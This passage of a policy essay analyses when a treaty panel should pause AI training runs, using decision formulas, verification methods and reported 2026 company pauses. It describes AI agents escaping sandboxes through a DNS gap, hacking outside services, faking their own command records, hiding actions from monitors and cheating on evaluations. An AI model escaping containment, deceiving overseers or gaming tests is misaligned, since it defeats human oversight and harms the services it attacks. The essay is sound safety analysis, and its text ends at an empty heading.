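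What a short order does relax is procedure. The judge can act without hearing the defendant, but then has to make up for it quickly. The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* require a hearing at the earliest possible time. The defendant can ask the court to dissolve the order on two days' notice, and the court must dissolve it if the party who obtained it does not pursue the case at the hearing. (A later section covers the bond that the applicant usually has to post.)

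To get an order without notice, the applicant also has to give specific facts that clearly show irreparable harm would occur before the other side can be heard. This is very close to requiring a high *h*. The court will not act on one side's account just because a two-week order imposes little burden. A treaty panel should also require such facts before it stops a run without first hearing the developer.

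### Food held on "reason to believe"

American food law gives more support to the original argument. A 2002 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) detain food if the agency had "credible evidence or information" of a threat of serious illness or death. In 2011 Congress replaced this standard with "reason to believe" that the food was adulterated or misbranded. In the commentary *FSMA Update*, food lawyer Carvajal (2011) called the new standard "much easier for FDA to meet". The FDA's *Criteria Used To Order Administrative Detention of Food* (2013) adopted the new standard permanently without change.

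The FDA can detain food for 20 days, plus another 10 if it needs them to start a court action, according to its *What You Need to Know About Administrative Detention of Foods* (2011). A district director or someone more senior must approve the order. If the owner appeals, the agency has five days to decide, and the detention ends automatically when its time runs out. According to the guide, the agency will have factual information behind each order, so "reason to believe" requires more than ignorance about what is in the food.

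The change supports only limited conclusions. Congress weakened the evidence required, but it also widened the range of food that could be detained to include adulterated or misbranded food that might cause only mild illness, or none. The FDA's *Criteria Used To Order Administrative Detention of Food* (2011) replaced only the criteria for detention, so Congress did not shorten detentions in exchange for the weaker standard. The agency also disclosed that it had never used the power under the old standard. That may be because the standard was too hard to meet, or because the agency's other tools worked well enough. It could already seize the food, ask the company to recall it, or refer the matter to a state.

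In its cost estimates, the FDA assumed that detention does some good only if the food is adulterated and holding it prevents more illness than these alternatives would. The main cost is the lost value of sound food. To set an upper limit, the agency assumed that 48% of detained food would be sound, which is the share of detained imports it later releases. With up to 223 detentions a year, the maximum cost was $50 million.

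A false-alarm rate near one half would be hard to accept for a year-long halt, but it can be reasonable for a short hold on food. People would eat most of a suspect shipment soon after it left the warehouse, so a test that finished three weeks later would come too late for many of them. This makes *h* high. The law therefore supports short holds on weak evidence where the harm would otherwise come quickly, which is true of only some training runs.

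American law has not adopted this standard everywhere. When the federal labour board asks a court to restrain an employer while the board hears a complaint, it has to show that it is likely to succeed, according to a Supreme Court ruling summarised by the law firm Severson. "Reasonable cause to believe" that the employer broke the law is not enough.

### Danger from existing models and from new ones

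Besides providing the better information included in the formulas, a pause gives researchers time to make models safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the benefit of that time. It covers the period from when a leading AI developer's models fully automate software engineering to when they outperform top experts at almost all mental work. Based on judgments from the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He notes that other forecasts are much lower, with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

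Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much stronger the model becomes, however long that takes. A pause in training stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues. Slowing down without learning anything increases the total danger, because the developer faces the same step hazard and more months of state hazard.

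The value of an extra month of pause, *v*, is

*v* = *mA* − *w*

Pausing is worthwhile when *mA* is larger than *w*, where *m* is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in a month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of staying with the current model. Gan measures hazard on a scale where a total of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% probability corresponds to *H* = 1.386.

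At the start of the scenario, each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, which makes *m* about 0.086. The current model is still fairly harmless, with *w* at 0.00235, so the first month of pause lowers total hazard by about 0.117. By Gan's formula, a one-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%, and a twelve-month pause would lower it to 40%. However, the 40% is an input, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to make the model match the AI Futures Project's judgment about a regime of strict outside assessment. Nobody has measured that productivity directly.

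The value of pausing falls as models improve, because less hazard lies ahead and staying at the current level becomes more dangerous. It turns negative at month 15.9. That point shifts to month 16.7 if the developer moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research during the pause, and to month 14.8 if it devotes all its computing power to customers.

A pause does the most good early, when models are weakest and warning signs are faintest, which is a problem for a rule that waits for evidence. This doesn't always hold, though. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time for a twelve-month pause is month 9.2. Even then, waiting for the best date lowers the chance of catastrophe only modestly, from 30% to 27%.

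If safety research achieves nothing, a pause in Gan's basic model only adds danger. But if computing power grows during the pause, a developer that resumes after a year has more chips and so spends less time in the later, more dangerous stages. In the scenario, a year-long pause in which researchers learned nothing would still cut the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points if it came at the start, but would raise it if it came after month 12.8. The reduction depends on the assumption that faster progress makes each step no more dangerous. Many people who worry about pauses expect faster progress to make each step more dangerous, because a sudden burst would leave less time to notice problems.

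Gan also estimates what customers would lose if a regulator promised both a limit on monthly danger and a delay of no more than a year. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the plan with the smallest loss among those he examines devotes all computing power to safety for 7.5 months and then resumes development. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service, but about half of the value of the first two years, and an 8% chance of catastrophe remains. If the regulator has to allow for safety research that is only 69% as productive, the five-year loss rises to 13%.

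Gan's pauses last for months and do not depend on evidence about any particular run, so a panel can't use his figures to decide where to set its trigger. But his distinction between hazards does show that *h* in the formulas above should count only the harm that stopping the run would prevent. If the main danger comes from a model that customers are already using, stopping the training of its successor does little to reduce it. Gan's model also suggests that a halt is worth more if the developer uses the time for repairs, as OpenAI did when it strengthened Astra's safeguards between its two findings.

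### When four weeks become a year

Critics can reasonably object that a pause may not stay short, which would make the first premise of the argument false. Officials may find it safer to extend a pause than to end one, and some temporary measures in other fields have lasted for years, as a later section describes.

If one pause in four turned into a year-long halt regardless of the test result, the threshold for pausing instead of doing nothing would rise from 1.9% to 4.1%. The threshold for pausing instead of training while testing would rise from 15.1% to about 30%. If every pause lasted a year, the first threshold would be 9.4%, the same as for an outright halt. A firm deadline therefore helps justify pausing on weak evidence. States that don't trust the release date should insist on stronger evidence at the start.

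### Guesses about harm and probability

The formulas also need numbers that nobody has. Posner admitted that judges usually can't quantify the factors in his formula, and courts have far more experience with broken contracts than AI assessors have with dangerous training runs.

This objection doesn't affect some of the results, because they don't depend on the size of the harm. Compared with doing nothing, the four-week pause is justified at odds 5.3 times lower than the year-long halt, whatever the values of *L* and *c*. If the alternative to pausing is to keep training during the tests, the pause needs weaker evidence than an outright halt only if *h* is greater than *d*/(*sD*), which is 8.5% with the illustrative values. A panel could therefore settle part of the question by asking whether a dangerous run would have more than about a one-in-twelve chance of doing its harm in the next month.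 This is still hard to judge, but the model's access to tools and networks gives engineers some basis for judging it.

The thresholds themselves depend on *L*, and a very large *L* makes the method useless for choosing between runs. If the harm is 100 times greater than in the example, an outright halt becomes better than a pause once *p* exceeds 0.9%. The panel in the earlier example put *p* at 2% before it saw any warning sign, so it would have to halt every new run. Someone who accepts both the greater harm and the 2% estimate has good reason to prefer a standing limit to a provisional halt.

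### A standing limit instead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be extremely dangerous, draws this conclusion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, possibly for decades. The treaty would prohibit runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would prohibit new runs of a size that developers have already completed.

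Scher and colleagues argue that limits have to come before evidence of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires much more intrusive inspection. Delay also allows chips to spread and gives states time to build secret facilities. They think even a five-year halt might be too short, because making superintelligence safe could take much longer.

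Their claim about prediction is a serious problem for provisional halts, as the formulas show. If the test catches only 30% of dangerous runs and the other values are unchanged, pausing is never the best choice. The panel should test without stopping the run when *p* is below about 12%, and halt outright when it is higher. A pause is useful mainly because it allows time for an assessment, so a poor assessment removes most of its advantage.

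But a standing limit is also based on a guess. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because, they acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A fixed limit would therefore allow more capable models over time, so the treaty would have to restrict research as well. They describe such restrictions as controversial and normally a bad idea, and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

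The institute makes a strong case against relying on provisional halts alone to prevent superintelligence. Its case against using them for misbehaviour that assessors can reproduce is weaker, and its own treaty would allow them for training runs that need monitoring.

### Rivals who keep training

The opposite objection is that any pause helps competitors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as warning that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gan uses figures from the AI Futures Project, which put the leading country four to eight months ahead and suggest that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader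 stopped.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each race or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. If the states are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. If they consider catastrophe bad enough, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. Between these extremes, either both would prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers acknowledge that the conditions for a moratorium currently appear limited. Their model shows that pausing can be in a state's interest, but only if its leaders already take the danger very seriously.

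Even if a joint moratorium would work, a provisional halt is different because it stops only the flagged run, not both sides, and the rival can keep training. A single four-week pause would shorten a leader's lead of four to eight months by between an eighth and a quarter. This loss belongs in *c* in the formulas. If it doubled the weekly cost of stopping, the threshold for pausing instead of training while testing would rise from 15.1% to about 26%.

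States could reduce that disadvantage by agreeing that nobody trains a model past the flagged model's level until the assessment ends. A rival whose own run is safe would then be held back by a fault in someone else's. Without such an agreement, the leading developer would probably lose more from pauses, because the strongest models are likely to set off a trigger first. Some of this should even out later, when the trailing developer reaches the same abilities and sets off the same trigger, provided inspectors are equally strict in both countries.

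## How much of the training to stop

In the hypothetical case of the model that switched off its recorder, the panel stopped only the training in which the model used tools. It could have ordered only closer monitoring, or stopped every comparable run in every member country. A wider order protects against more of what the panel doesn't yet understand. It also does more harm if the alarm is false, and governments will be slower to accept it on weak evidence.

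### Eight possible orders

| Order | Danger it removes | Danger it leaves | Main cost | What an inspector must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | Harm that staff can spot and stop in time | Anything the monitors miss | Computing power and staff time | Complete logs, alerts, and a test of the off switch |
| No outside tools | Attacks through permitted connections | Holes in the barrier | Slower progress on skills that need tools | Network settings and traffic |
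| No training on risky tasks | New bad habits from those tasks | Habits already learned, and risky tasks nobody spotted | Lost skills and review time | The full task list and samples of the model's attempts |
| No use in AI research | The model speeding up or sabotaging work on its successors | Every other use of the model | Slower research | What staff and AI agents ask the model to do |
| Cap on computing power | Fast gains in ability | Slow gains, and whatever the model can do now | Chips moved to other work | How many chips there are and what they are doing |
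| Frozen checkpoint | Further change in the model | Harm from running the model as it is | Delay to the run | The saved file and any copies |
| Stop to the whole run | Further training, and the developer's own use of the model | Other runs, theft, escaped copies | Delay and idle chips | That no other cluster has picked up the run |
| Stop to all comparable runs | The same fault at other developers | Models already in service, secret runs | Delay for everyone, including safe runs | Every large cluster in every member country |

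The table lists the orders roughly from cheapest to most expensive, but a more expensive order isn't always safer. A developer under a cap on computing power can still connect its model to the internet, so a ban on outside tools may cost less and prevent more. A developer can still run a frozen checkpoint, but an order to stop the whole run forbids this except in the assessors' tests.

Extra monitoring is the only order that lets all the work continue. Under the system OpenAI introduced in summer 2026, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine its actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a large burden, but far smaller than the burden of stopping. The company has also acknowledged that this kind of monitoring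 misses some misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The best evidence for removing risky tasks comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Researchers trained a model on 80 real reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with their graders) in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. They tested it in simulations where another model made up the results of its actions. It tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

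So flawed tasks can cause dangerous behaviour, though training on 80 flawed environments together exposes a model to them much more heavily than an ordinary run does. An inspector would still have to find the flawed tasks. When Anthropic reviewed its environments in April, it flagged more than 10% of those in use, and it later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings. Removing a task also doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. In February, Anthropic dealt with that problem by discarding three days of Mythos Preview's training and resuming from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began.

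### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests four ways for a government to slow a developer. The group spent about a week on them and calls them tentative. It wrote them for American law but considers them promising for an international agreement too.

The simplest option is a temporary pause in which developers may use their computing power only for external inference (running finished models for customers). Developers can't train anything, but they can still earn money. They could get around part of the rule by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run models.

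A milder version reserves 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Since regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, developers would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of the code. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay for the computing and hand the results to its rivals. The rule also has to ban training on customers' data and buying data made by AI. Otherwise a friendly customer could run the practice attempts for reinforcement learning and send them to the developer.

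Another option is to limit which models may help with AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much shorter restriction of the same kind. Auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The group thinks this is feasible after some trial and error.

The group prefers a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's future operations, and the government would forbid anything above, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group admits that this limit is very high. If three companies each operated at 1% a month, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months.

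The customers-only rule is the most useful of the four for a provisional halt. A government could impose it with little preparation, and a false alarm would cost less because the company could still earn money from its chips. The 70/25/5 split could serve as a partial restriction. A risk ceiling would take too long to set up for a 30-day order, and it depends on assessors' judgment, which a government could influence to hurt a company it disliked. But assessors who already had the necessary access could use a risk ceiling to decide when a confirmed halt should end.

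None of these options is enough if the model itself is the problem. If staff catch a model trying to make its successor loyal to it, the group says, the best response is to take that model out of use until good safeguards are in place. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in July 2026, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

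### OpenAI's pause in July and August

The same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in any job on its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then examined each job to decide whether it could safely resume.

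OpenAI's narrower pause attracted more attention. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments, attacked them in tests and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, until 28 August according to its *Path to Astra*, and meanwhile studied how models behaved in smaller runs. Other research and work on customer products continued.

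OpenAI said it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before starting the large run, but set no measurable standard. That gives a company useful flexibility, but under a treaty, two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the run was allowed to start.

### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored collection of web pages. When its searches failed, it began testing its restrictions. It found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used that gap to reach a public chatbot. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France and then sent 18 requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

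OpenAI's monitors flagged the agent about 15 minutes after it reached an outside service, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The automatic stop had failed, so staff had to end the run by hand. OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in the same way. It had misread some of the alerts, assuming that an agent that didn't find its answer had never got out.

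OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The phrase "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference, so it is unclear whether pretraining had to stop. An inspector could not enforce an order with the same ambiguity.

The condition for resuming was clearer than in August. OpenAI had to confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses). It had teams of AI agents try to escape from the research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, and used them to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier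 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The 11 days in that headline begin on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the single affected training run. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, OpenAI decided on the wider pause on 25 September, so that pause seems to have lasted only about six days. A treaty would need to specify which of those dates counts as the start.

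The flagged model never went back into training. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI planned a new run with additional alignment measures, even though the original reward had correctly penalised the escape. A saved checkpoint makes a halt reversible in principle, but a developer that no longer trusts the model may discard the work. OpenAI lost that work because of what it learned about the model, so the loss shouldn't be counted against the pause.

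According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said in a 30 November essay that the September pause was a real competitive setback. They appear to have given no figure. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's pause followed three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running hacking evaluations on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped running its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

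During the pause, Anthropic built a detector for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. In evaluations, the detector blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The version for training needed changes, because if a model loses reward each time it is detected, it may learn to avoid detection. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments remained paused until someone could review them by hand, and others until an updated detector was ready.

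This was the most selective of the three pauses, because Anthropic released environments from the pause as they became safe enough. It would be a good model for a treaty panel with a full list of environments and staff able to review them. Anthropic did not say how many environments it had paused or give exact dates, so outsiders can't judge how much training stopped.

### Danger outside the restricted part

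The strongest reason to stop all training is that the panel may not know where the danger is. In its August account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI traced the activity to a research model that it never intended to release. The two-week pause applied to models intended for deployment, so a treaty order copied from that pause alone would have missed the model responsible. OpenAI's earlier stop on code and internet tools did cover its research clusters.

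The incidents Anthropic reported all happened during evaluations, so a halt that covered only training would not have prevented any of them. A panel worried about what a model might do should therefore restrict testing and internal use as well as training, while leaving assessors a secure place to work.

A ban on outside tools also gives only limited protection. The September agent already had no permission to use the live internet. In the training runs behind the July attack, many environments gave agents no internet access or way to communicate with each other, yet the agents built their own message board. A capable model will test any disconnection, so ordering a developer to disconnect its model helps only if the disconnection works.

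But these cases don't all favour a full stop. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades OpenAI made after the July attack were insufficient. A wider pause in August might not have prevented the September escape, because the fault was in the test for restarting. OpenAI would have restarted with the same gap in its DNS filter unless someone had found it.

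The sequence OpenAI followed in July seems sensible for a treaty too. When nobody understands the cause, the panel could stop all training and tool use for the flagged model for a few days, then allow activities to resume as assessors rule them out as the cause. If the panel starts with a narrow order and has to widen it later, the model keeps running while assessors know least about it.

### When a partial restriction is enough

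The earlier formulas show how precise a partial restriction has to be. Suppose it costs a fraction *a* of what a full pause costs and prevents a fraction *b* of the harm that a full pause would prevent during the assessment. Using the same symbols as before, the partial restriction is better than testing without any restriction when

*p*/(1−*p*) > (*a*/*b*) × *cd*/(*hsL*)

and a full pause is better than the partial restriction when

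*p*/(1−*p*) > [(1−*a*)/(1−*b*)] × *cd*/(*hsL*)

With the earlier illustrative values, *cd*/(*hsL*) is 0.178. If banning only outside tools costs 20% as much as a full pause and prevents 80% of the harm, it is the best choice when the chance of danger is between 4.3% and about 42%. In the earlier example, one warning sign put that chance at 9% and two put it at 34%. Both fall within this range, so one or two signs would now justify the ban on tools but not a full pause.

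If the panel has misjudged the source of the danger and the ban prevents only 30% of the harm, that range shrinks to between 10.6% and 16.9%. One sign would then justify only testing, and two would justify a full pause. If *b* is smaller than *a*, the partial restriction is never the best choice.

The panel must therefore judge whether the restriction removes a larger share of the danger than of the developer's useful work. That is likely when the evidence points to one mechanism, such as a faulty grader or an open network connection. If the worry is only that the model has become too capable in general, the panel has no reason to think that stopping any one activity would do more good than harm. Evasion also lowers *b*, so a restriction that nobody can verify may do little good even if it targets the right activity.

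### Verifying a pause

A stop is easiest to verify when it covers a whole data centre, because idle chips use little power and send little data. A stop to one run is harder to verify because the developer could copy the checkpoint to another cluster and continue there, so inspectors have to know where all the large clusters are. Under a partial restriction the chips stay busy, so inspectors have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work.

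*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways to check compliance. One is compute accounting, in which the developer keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, perhaps by re-running some of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and then work out whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation. For example, a cluster of 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day pause. If inspectors can explain 95% of them, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 1,000 chips running for the whole pause. That is too little to continue a frontier run at full speed, but enough for a good deal of secret work.

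Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. For example, chips could be arranged in groups of 128, with fast links within each group and only slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text a model sends to customers, but not the much larger weight updates that groups exchange during a large training run. This would suit a customers-only rule, since inspectors could enforce it without reading the developer's code.

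The method is less reassuring for reinforcement learning, where much of the work consists of the model attempting tasks. An inspector who sees only traffic can mistake this for serving customers. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining and acknowledge that agreements may later have to focus on other stages. They expect most of the methods they describe to need years of research, though inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately.

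Partial restrictions therefore disrupt developers least but are the hardest for rival states to check. The AI Futures Project thinks that countries making an agreement without preparation might each have to shut down the large majority of their AI chips temporarily. If so, they could not use a narrower order in a crisis that came before they had prepared, even if it fitted the evidence well. A single country could use such an order sooner, because auditors embedded in the company could interview staff and inspect records of its computing jobs directly.

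Company pauses fall well short of this standard. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and disclosed it on 23 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. An agreement should require outside evaluators to verify repairs before a restart, because a rival government otherwise has no reason to believe that the exit condition has been met.

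### The flagged run or its rivals' runs too

In August the two leading American developers appeared to respond to similar problems in opposite ways. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed its own pause, which had probably begun by the time it made that argument. Neither company could have known from public statements how much the other had stopped. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Altman and Brockman complain of this uncertainty in their November essay, and it is one reason they want shared standards.

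Whether rivals should stop depends on what caused the alarm. The gap in the DNS filter was OpenAI's own mistake, and stopping a Chinese run because of it would have made nobody safer. The tendency to escape seems to be more widespread. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had seen similar behaviour in their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic have named their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the problem. If developers train models in similar ways, a fault in one developer's model is some evidence of a fault in the others'.

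An automatic stop for everyone would still be a mistake. If six comparable runs each had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, a false alarm would stop all six in about one month in four. A developer that was far behind could also abuse the rule by setting off an alarm in its own run, losing little while stopping the leader's run for a month.

A better rule would stop the flagged run and require every developer with a comparable run to put its model through the same test, under inspection, within about a week. Developers whose models failed, or that refused the test, would have to stop too, and the others could continue. This would catch a shared fault without stopping developers whose models don't have it. The flagged developer would still lose ground to any that continued, so states might combine this rule with the limit suggested earlier, under which nobody trains past the flagged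 model's level until the assessment ends. Inspectors would then have to measure the abilities of every leading model during the pause, and states that don't fully trust one another would have to trust those measurements.

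## How long a full assessment takes

A review deadline has to give assessors enough time to learn whether a run is dangerous. If it's too short, the panel will decide on much the same evidence that started the halt, and if it's too long, a false alarm will delay the developer more than necessary. The investigations that followed the incidents of July 2026 are the best guide to the right length, because the dates of several are public.

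An assessment has eight steps. Assessors get access to the model, its logs and the developer's staff, and prepare tests that can detect the suspected danger. They then try to draw out the model's full ability with better instructions and tools, and repeat the tests often enough to rule out luck. If the danger condition compares the model with people ("as good as a professional hacker", for example), they also need human results. After that they analyse the records, hear the developer's reply and give the panel a finding to decide on. Some of these steps can overlap, but the developer can't reply until the analysis is written.

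### METR's four weeks at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation on 29 July, and METR published its findings four weeks later, on 26 August. In that time, its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits.

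OpenAI had the drafts for about ten of the remaining days, over four rounds of feedback and redaction. Some of this delay was useful. METR had estimated that its transcripts (records of each agent's actions and reasoning) covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30%, and then supplied a nearly complete set.

The extra visits changed the findings. On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts and received the full record of the agents' message board late on the last day. They told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On the third visit, they received about 1,200 transcripts and learned that agents had faked some of the records of their own commands. The fakes they found were small experiments and appeared in about 7% of transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the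 first visit, METR would have relied on those records without knowing that some were fake.

METR did not get nearly complete data until 17 days after the agreement, even though OpenAI was cooperating. A developer that wanted to stall could take much longer.

The volume of data was another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR used AI agents to read them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents overlooked data and reported nonexistent differences between datasets, and METR expects that it missed other errors. But it says that without the agents, the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available.

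METR also had a narrower task than a treaty panel would have. It investigated what the agents did and how they reasoned. Its agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would do worse things elsewhere, and whether OpenAI's repairs would work. A panel deciding whether to restart training would need to consider all three.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. That was a sensible precaution, but a halt order should require the developer to keep a copy that assessors can run somewhere secure.

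### Quick reviews and later corrections

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked faster after its own incident, partly because it already had all the data. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They reviewed all the runs over the following "hours and days" with automated scans and expert reading, and published their findings on 4 August, a week after the alert.

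The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so noticing it took longer than stopping it. A week was enough to establish that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 10 runs, but not how likely the behaviour was in other settings or when the main agent understood that its actions were real.

A quick review can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts before disclosing its three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no further cases as serious.

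Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the models appeared to attack real computers because they believed they were in a simulation. Staff later reran the most worrying case from several points, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model, Mythos 5, usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

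The three incidents in the July disclosure were real, but the count was incomplete and the explanation was wrong. A panel can therefore put some trust in a quick review's account of what a model did, but it should be much more cautious about the review's explanation of why the model did it and its estimate of how often.

METR has now agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents too. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, twice as long as METR took from agreement to publication for its OpenAI investigation, and the two sides can extend it. Even then, the investigation may not reveal the cause, since Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning despite having full access to its own training data.

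### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes more time would not help. METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

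The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) published three estimates, which depend on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
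|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Repeating the same tasks would reduce the random error in each of the three estimates, but METR would still have to decide which one to use, because all three come from the same attempts and differ only in the scoring. Discarding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The model would probably cheat on those tasks again, so more runs would add little.

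If an agreement set its danger condition at 50 hours, the model would be below that threshold under METR's usual scoring rule and above it under the other two. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, while counting it as success can overstate that ability. The agreement therefore has to specify the scoring rule before anyone sees the results.

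Assessors could also build new tasks without the loopholes. They would then need to find people to attempt the tasks, and a 40-hour task takes a person a full working week. Including recruitment and checking, this is feasible in a long assessment but hard to fit into a month.

METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. But it based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A treaty panel would find this less satisfactory, because the developer supplied some of the evidence and a trend can't show whether a particular model has departed from it.

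### How many clean runs are enough

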